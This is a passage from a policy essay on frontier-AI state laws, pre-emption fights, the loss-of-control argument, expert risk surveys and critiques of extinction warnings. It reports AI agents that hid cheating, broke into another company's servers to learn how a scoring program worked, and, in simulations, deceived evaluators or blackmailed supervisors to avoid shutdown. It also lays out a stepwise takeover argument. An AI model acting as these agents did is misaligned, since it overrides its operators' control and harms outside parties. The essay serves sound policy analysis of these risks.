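The threshold can still be useful for deciding who must publish a framework. Using it to decide who may train a model at all would be much harder to justify, because a mistake would then either stop harmless research or let a dangerous project continue.

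### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers rather than models or uses. American law already takes this approach, called entity-based regulation, in fields such as banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. The trigger might be a company's annual spending on AI research or computation. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

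This approach would cover o1-mini because OpenAI is a large developer, whatever the size of a particular model. It would also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or leaking research secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier law should mainly help the public and government understand the risks, at least for now. A law that applied to the whole company would let officials ask about an experiment before anyone knew how many operations it would need.

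SB 53 already supervises developers in part. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model and that have enough revenue. The framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company can leave out its smaller ones. The whistleblower section protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those too small for the framework, so an employee could report a danger that the company had no duty to assess.

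Revenue is a poor trigger for rules on internal deployment, however, because the danger of a model escaping doesn't depend on whether the company has customers. Suppose a well-funded start-up spends $3 billion on a frontier model and uses it only to design the next one. With nothing to sell, it would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, and California would not require a framework or a summary of the risks of internal use. A trigger based on research spending would cover it.

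Entity-based rules also have gaps. They would not cover a small team that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, or the researcher whose hacking tool took customer data from WorkOS. A company might also move research into a separate firm to stay below a spending limit, though SB 53 reduces this problem for revenue by counting affiliates together. Spending shows which companies are likely to be at the frontier, but it is no better than computation at showing which of their projects are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that entity-based rules should replace all others. A sensible law might use spending to decide which companies must report regularly, and impose duties such as containing a hacking test on anyone who carries out the relevant activity.

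### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The public can't yet tell how well companies have complied, because California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but it will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

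The fullest assessment so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer. It describes a dilemma much like Collingridge's. SB 53 addresses it by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and allowing government to check their claims. The title phrase comes from the California report that preceded the law.

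Singer and colleagues support the approach but think it incomplete. They want California to improve how it evaluates models, ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law: one writer to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives the reports, and Ball, who advised on the project, to OpenAI. These moves are a reason to check their judgment of the companies' good faith, but the contributors' recommendations would mostly give companies more to do.

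The incidents of 2026 suggest that verification is the weaker half. SB 53 required large developers to have a plan for identifying incidents, but OpenAI still did not act on its early warnings in time. A published plan could help an investigator show that the company had failed to follow it, but officials could not have learned from the plan in June that the agents were reaching the internet.

SB 53 also gives officials few ways to act once they know about a problem. The law's only remedy for breaches of its safety duties is a civil penalty, which the attorney general must seek in court. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November and asked a judge to change how the company tests its models, he relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law. Lawmakers meant SB 53 mainly to produce information for later laws, so it is too early to conclude that it has failed. The first official report will give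 some idea of whether it is producing that information.

### The fight over federal law

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature passed applied only to models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An amendment then replaced much of the text with California's, including its definition of covered models. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

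Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

A June 2026 draft bill in the US House of Representatives would instead bar states from regulating model development for three years. Lawyers call this kind of federal override pre-emption. The draft would leave development to the federal government and use to the states. The three state laws described here would be at risk, while Colorado's rules on hiring tools would probably survive because they govern decisions about people. Some duties would be hard to classify, and a court might have to decide, for example, whether protecting an employee who reports a danger counts as regulating development.

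California, New York and Illinois have the same thresholds for computation and revenue and nearly identical definitions of catastrophe. A company that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have done most of what the other two states require. The usual argument for pre-emption is that a company can't sensibly follow fifty different laws. That problem is mild so far, though it could get worse if more states legislate or if their officials count computation differently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, does find that governments still disagree about important definitions and which companies to cover.

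Each of the state laws lets a company meet the state's incident-reporting requirement by following a federal standard that officials have approved as at least roughly equivalent. Illinois will accept such a standard only if it also requires independent audits. Congress could therefore simplify compliance by writing a federal standard that meets these conditions, without forbidding states to act.

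If a three-year bar on state rules began in January 2027, Congress would lose much of the evidence that states were about to collect. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, and its first official report is due by January 2029. Pre-emption makes more sense when federal rules replace the state ones. Without replacements, no American law would require developers to tell officials about the risks of internal deployment, although other laws, such as those on hacking and negligence, would still apply.

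The White House has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. These commitments resemble parts of the Illinois law, but nobody can enforce them in court. State law could make some of them enforceable. If a company promised an outside auditor in its framework under California's SB 53 and then broke that promise, the state could seek a penalty. California would lose that power if Congress overrode SB 53.

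Britain has no binding law on frontier AI developers, though nothing bars it from passing one. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill to carry out Labour's election promise. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. British officials can test models when companies cooperate, but companies have less reason to agree the more they have to hide. If a company refused, no frontier law would let officials compel it.

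## What the warnings about loss of control claim

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. Researchers and AI executives have publicly warned of something like this since at least 2015. Their letters and essays called for quite different things, and several didn't call for any law, though people often treat them as a single appeal for regulation.

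The two most detailed warnings appeared in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. On 28 September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urged governments in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* to prepare for AI systems that take over AI research and development (R&D). Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

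| Date | Warning | Who signed or wrote it | What it asked for | Law, pause or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on AI | Stephen Hawking, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others | Research on making AI beneficial and keeping it under control | Neither |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Musk and others | Developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if they refused | Pause, by law if necessary |
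| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of others | Priority for the risk of extinction from AI, as for pandemics and nuclear war | Neither |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Experts and public figures | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Law: a ban that could later end |
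| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development | Neither |
| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei | Outside evaluators inside every frontier company, by law; limits on the pace of progress; talks with other governments | Law, without a halt |
| September 2026 | *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* | Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others | Compulsory reports, auditors inside companies, safety requirements and a speed limit | Law, with the option of a pause |

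The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence, and someone could sign it while opposing every law described so far. The July letter is more specific, but it calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The text that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asks for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but the letter leaves open when anyone should use them.

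The 2023 pause letter went further, arguing that companies should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, according to the copy on Longterm Wiki. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the law on medicines does. The October 2025 statement applies a similar test only to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

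Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because models could not yet act coherently in the world and researchers would have had little to study. He believes researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to shut down high-stakes experiments. The South Korean journalist Jeong Seung-pil (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, reports that they would also let regulators cut back or suspend development at a company that fails to meet safety standards.

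### The argument in five steps

The warnings rarely spell out every step, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI systems will surpass people at planning and research, including research on AI.
2. Their goals may differ from the ones their makers intended.
3. A system with different goals may resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
4. It could gain the means to prevail over the people trying to stop it.
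5. People may not stop it in time.

If someone gives each step a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. At 60% a step it is about 8%, and at 30% it is about 0.2%. Two people who disagree moderately about every step can therefore reach very different estimates for the conclusion. The calculation is only a rough guide, because AI could also cause a disaster without some of the steps.

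### Surpassing people at research

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies measured their own systems, and neither result shows that the remaining work will be as easy to automate.

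Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI R&D today. A company can run many copies of an AI system that does research at once, so Chan and colleagues think full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These systems would help build better successors, which would do still more research. Chan and colleagues call the possible result an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less.

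Whether that happens depends partly on how quickly research gets harder. In a simple example, the AI systems that do all of a company's research take 12 months to double their ability, which also doubles the amount of research they can do in a month. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much work, they finish it in 9 months and the one after that in less than 7, so progress keeps speeding up. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though machines do all the research. A shortage of chips would also slow progress, because any number of researchers would still need computers to test their ideas.

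The paper acknowledges that limited hardware, diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). In the paper's view, preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome these obstacles. Some programs already improve themselves in a limited way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at finding further ones. But the essay cautions that such results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

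The argument assumes only that AI systems will eventually plan and do research better than people can. It doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, though one would make the danger more urgent. If progress is slow, people will have longer to prepare.

### Goals that nobody intended

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for success at practice tasks. If a model earns the reward by cheating and nobody notices, the training makes it more likely to cheat again. Two sceptics writing in the Breakthrough Journal describe how this may have led to the break-in at Hugging Face. They call themselves longstanding supporters of technological progress and claim no expertise in AI. They explain that training had rewarded the agents for cheating undetected and for hiding it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, a practically unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment.

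The same writers doubt that any of this points to a takeover. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and they note that every high-profile incident happened while developers were testing models' limits. They also consider the idea of misalignment incoherent. People call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it ignores an instruction and hacks a website to find an answer. Those who use the word seem to assume that humans share a single will for the model to serve, yet armies are already building AI weapons to kill people.

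This is a good objection to promises to align AI with humanity as a whole. It is a weaker objection to the argument about control, which requires only that a system pursue something its operators don't want. OpenAI's staff didn't need a theory of human values to know that they wanted their agents to stay out of another company's servers. The bioweapon case is a different problem because the model does exactly what a dangerous person asks.

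The point about released models is fair and should reassure customers, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because the Hugging Face agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

### Resisting correction

An agent with almost any goal might try to prevent a shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or want power, because it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, mentions reports that models in controlled simulations tried to deceive their evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were going to shut them down.

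Simulations are weak evidence, however. A model's training text includes many stories about blackmail and rebellious machines, and the model may be imitating one. The Breakthrough writers similarly think that the Hugging Face agents copied human strategies, and see little evidence that they acted of their own volition. LeCun argued in 2017 that the wish to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, and TVW reports that he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown.

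The usual reply is that resistance doesn't require volition or a wish to dominate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into the company's servers mostly to find out how a scoring program worked. A model that imitates a blackmailer could also do harm if it had access to real email. LeCun's argument is a good answer to the idea that intelligence by itself produces ambition, but it doesn't rule out conflict over something as minor as a test score.

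Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. If he is right, a group of agents might resist correction even if no single agent tried to save itself. A company would then find it harder to test for the problem by threatening to shut down one agent at a time.

The best reason for doubt is that OpenAI could still stop its agents once it understood what they had done. The incident showed that agents can evade rules when nobody is watching, but not that they can keep doing so once a company notices and wants to stop them.

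### The means to prevail

This step has the least direct evidence. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards. Amodei has unusual access to unreleased models, but he gives no calculation for this forecast. Even if it came true, the loss would be far smaller than human extinction.

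A more lethal possibility is a disease. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) notes that AI has already helped scientists design new viruses. But those scientists had laboratories and chose to do the work. An AI system acting against people's wishes would need someone to make the virus for it, or equipment it could control.

The Breakthrough writers criticise a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. By their account, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone, although hundreds of millions or even billions might die. But it found extinction through geoengineering plausible, since AI might secretly make huge quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry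 couldn't also make more warheads. That is a good question, but one answer may be that RAND ruled out nuclear war too quickly.

People who take the risk seriously often reply that nobody can predict how a more capable opponent will win. A beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI system starts without factories, soldiers or any legal right to own things. It would have to acquire these while people could still refuse to provide them.

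The Breakthrough writers conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, because a catastrophe that left survivors would be unthinkable too. Similarly, the state laws on frontier models already define catastrophe to include harm far short of extinction. A legislator who doubts that AI could kill everyone may still find a smaller catastrophe likely enough to justify those laws.

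### Stopping in time

The July letter argued that competition makes every company and country reluctant to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies would both prefer that each spend an extra year on safety. A company that slows down alone can lose customers to its rival, and one that carries on while its rival slows down can win them, so each keeps going whatever it expects the other to do. This is why Musk wanted a regulator to make every team pause, though a national regulator couldn't bind a company in another country.

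Governments had shown little interest in slowing down. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei expects legislation to take too long, so he wants companies to agree on standards in the meantime.

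People may also fail to notice the danger, as OpenAI failed to act on its early warnings. Dawn Song, a Meta vice-president who co-wrote the September paper, said companies now need AI to monitor AI agents, Jeong reports. If the monitoring system has the same flaws as the agents, it may miss the same things.

Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, takes the risk very seriously but rejects the companies' account of why they can't stop. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his view that they exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own. OpenAI did pause some of its own training, which supports him, but only after the attack on Hugging Face, another company. Future systems may not produce such an obvious warning while people can still switch them off.

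### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

The five steps describe a conflict that could begin suddenly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of something similar, a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

People might also lose influence gradually, without any conflict. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing more and more power to AI as it automates the economy. They already delegate some decisions about whom to kill in war, he said. In a hypothetical case, a welfare office lets a program check claims for missing documents, then recommend decisions, and later decide all but the disputed ones. Each change saves money and reduces errors. After ten years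 nobody in the office knows how to assess a claim, so the managers can't overrule the program. If banks, courts and ministries all did the same, people might lose control of their institutions.

This version of the argument assumes that the change would be permanent, but not that an AI system would fight back or could win a fight. The assumption of permanence is its weak point, because a slow change gives people time to notice what they are losing and reverse it, as long as they still have the skills and political power. Competition could stop them, because an office that goes back to human staff may cost more to run than its competitors.

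The two versions call for different laws. Rules on internal deployment might prevent a sudden takeover by a model that nobody has released, but they would do almost nothing about the welfare office. Rules on how AI is used suit the office much better. For example, Colorado's requirement for a human reviewer who can overturn a decision gives an employer some reason to keep people who know how to make one. Someone can therefore believe that AI poses an existential risk and still think that the most important rules are those on how people use it.

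Chan and colleagues also warn of a danger from people. If AI accelerates its own development, a company or country with a modest lead could make that lead decisive, and its leaders could use it to escape the checks on their power. This could happen even if the AI remained perfectly obedient, so a law that only made systems easier to control would not help, and might even make them more useful to such leaders.

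### What researchers told the surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the latest round, it emailed invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes them in detail.

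The survey asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so about half the respondents gave at least that figure. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. A year earlier, 1,321 people had answered the same question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

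The researchers disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. He exaggerates only slightly when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

In November 2026 TVW quoted Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence with current methods. He said that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The 10% is correct, but respondents were estimating the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so someone who expected everyone to survive under the rule of machines could also have answered 10%. The question also didn't include the condition "if we keep building it". A researcher who expected governments to step in before a disaster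 might have given a lower number than if asked what would happen without intervention. Scher's sentence may therefore overstate how many deaths the researchers expected, or understate how dangerous they thought unrestricted development would be.

Wording greatly affected another part of the survey. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When it asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The two questions sound almost equivalent, but the answers are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, according to Portfolio. Given this inconsistency, the researchers' answers about extinction are probably sensitive to wording too.

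Estimates also depend on what counts as a bad outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI and judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. A loss of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe in this study even if nobody died, so the result can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts result, though it sounds much more alarming.

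The low response rate leaves more room for error. About half of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher. If only 30% of those who ignored the invitation would have given an estimate that high, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%, and the true median would be below 10%. The bias could also go the other way. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The survey was mostly about AI progress in general, so people did not have to care about extinction to take part. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may attract researchers especially optimistic about what AI can achieve.

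Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event about AI and existential risk at Harvard University, the organisers put a similar question to the audience, and the median answer was around 50%, five times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, though the question was also slightly different, since it was about unimpeded AI development.

Some surveys measure support for policies directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is more useful to a legislator who wants to know what researchers would support, but it reveals little about how large they think the danger is. A researcher could want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment and still consider extinction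 very unlikely.

### What a signature or an estimate is worth

Signing a letter shows that someone was willing to endorse its text, which may commit them to very little. The 1,134 people who signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day all worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They were well placed to know how much of the research AI was doing. Their letter is good evidence that many insiders wanted the ability to slow down, but not that they expected extinction, which it never mentions. Signing seems to have taken little courage, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Even so, 267 of the signers stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), so the public can't tell what they knew.

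Everyone who signed the September paper did so in a personal capacity, so Pachocki's signature does not commit OpenAI to a speed limit. Hinton and Bengio don't speak for their whole field either. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reports that LeCun, often described with them as one of the three "godfathers" of AI, took no part in the paper. The three disagree on the question, so their reputations can't settle it.

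Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Irving says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams and Hubinger might agree about the technology and differ only about whether governments will act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that contains his November proposals for legislation, Amodei argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

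Several of the most quoted estimates also come from a selected group. Smartmania reports that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of the leading AI companies and had published 12 of the interviews by the time of its article. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Safety team members have thought about the problem more than most of their colleagues, but many chose the work because they were already worried. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her too, since an AI company pays her salary.

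None of these people has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, so nobody can check their estimates against experience. They also know more about some steps of the argument than others. An engineer who watches AI write most of her company's code has good evidence about whether it will soon do AI research, but no special knowledge of whether a machine could secretly take over a country's industry or how quickly a parliament would respond.

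## The criticism that existential-risk warnings misdirect regulation

A warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still lead to bad law. Critics of the warnings about extinction make four complaints. They say the warnings distract lawmakers from harm AI already does, help large companies shape the rules, justify controls that concentrate too much power, and lead governments to restrict the technology when they should be protecting the things it might attack. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others, but people often treat them as a single complaint. TVW, for example, reports in one sentence that sceptics fear both distraction and rules that favour large technology companies.

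### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four researchers replied on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to tell real media from synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

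*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. The four wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Their argument is partly about blame, because a letter about powerful digital minds makes the machine look responsible. Companies choose to reject job applicants with a biased program or to underpay the people who label their training data, and a law can forbid those choices.

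The editors of *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy countries decide which risk counts as the most important. It cites Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before today's language models existed.

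All these critics assume that attention is scarce, so that concern about extinction reduces concern about discrimination. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

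The extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be chance after a correction for the number of things the researchers tested. If concern were a fixed quantity, this rating should have fallen. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

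In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. An effect as large as 0.42 points would probably have shown up there, so the earlier result may have been a fluke.

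Warnings about extinction may not even be persuasive enough to crowd out other messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign on AI or study policy, argue that messages centred on existential risk have not led to sustained public action. They found that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

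However, the experiments measured public concern, not how legislators spend their time. Participants could rate both kinds of danger eight out of ten, but a committee that spends an hour on one can't spend that hour on the other. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of lobbying and news coverage on the people who write laws.

The laws that legislators pass give a rough idea of how they spend their time. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 AI laws enacted by American states by late November 2025. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), 19 dealt only with government's own use of AI, and only one, California's SB 53, was a frontier safety law. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, which covers the whole year, counted 67 deepfake laws and added New York's frontier law.

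The pattern continued in the first half of 2026, when states enacted 109 more AI laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Fourteen covered companion chatbots (programs that act as a friend or partner), and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier companies, but no state enacted a full frontier law that year until Illinois did in July.

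These figures understate the attention frontier laws received, because they count a minor deepfake law the same as SB 53, which came after a year of argument and a veto. They also end before the break-in at Hugging Face. Soon after the break-in, members of Congress introduced two bills. One would require developers to publish safety cases (arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), and the other would require them to be able to switch their systems off quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes both bills but cautions that it may be too soon to credit the incident for them.

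Campaigners against algorithmic discrimination have suffered a defeat. Brennen writes that there was a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in 2026, chiefly because Colorado scaled back its law. The year before, no state passed a law like Colorado's, and Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest. But other causes explain this better than extinction warnings do. Businesses complained about the cost of Colorado's rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing officials to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order said federal policy should leave state laws on child safety and data centres alone, and legislators in both parties then passed many such laws.

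The claim that existential-risk warnings are a distraction has more support when applied to research than to lawmaking. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that AI safety research focuses heavily on what models are capable of. Far less research examines how criminals actually use AI, which a legislator would need to know to write a sensible law. They want more money for such research and think people with different views of AI can compromise on funding it.

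Some measures address both sets of worries. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one danger from AI tends to reinforce concern about others. A law that made companies disclose how they trained and tested their models would help people looking for racial bias as well as those looking for dangerous abilities. SB 53 does not do both, because it covers only catastrophes.

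### Regulatory capture

Large AI companies warn about their own products and ask governments to regulate them, which makes many people suspicious. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. In its review of the subject, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses economist Bruce Yandle's well-known account of how capture can start. Baptists support a ban on alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competitors. In the AI debate, people who sincerely fear extinction would be the Baptists, and companies hoping for rules that their rivals can't afford would be the bootleggers.

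AI is prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers hurrying to protect the public from a perceived technological threat may instead expose the public to capture, which is harder to notice and lasts longer.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), looked for evidence of regulatory capture in American AI policy. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics and think-tank experts, but also with one serving and one former congressional staffer. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. They define capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public interest, so a company's successful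 lobbying for a good law does not count.

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said AI developers had little to protect because their products were not yet a commercial success, a reason that has weakened now that the companies have many paying customers. The other thought legal barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence it had.

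Seventeen interviews can't show how common a practice is, and these took place before the fight over SB 1047 ended. But other evidence also suggests that companies use much of their influence against regulation. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Their interviewees said that trade associations generally opposed any rules on general-purpose AI, and that some companies which supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. The venture capital firm a16z announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy".

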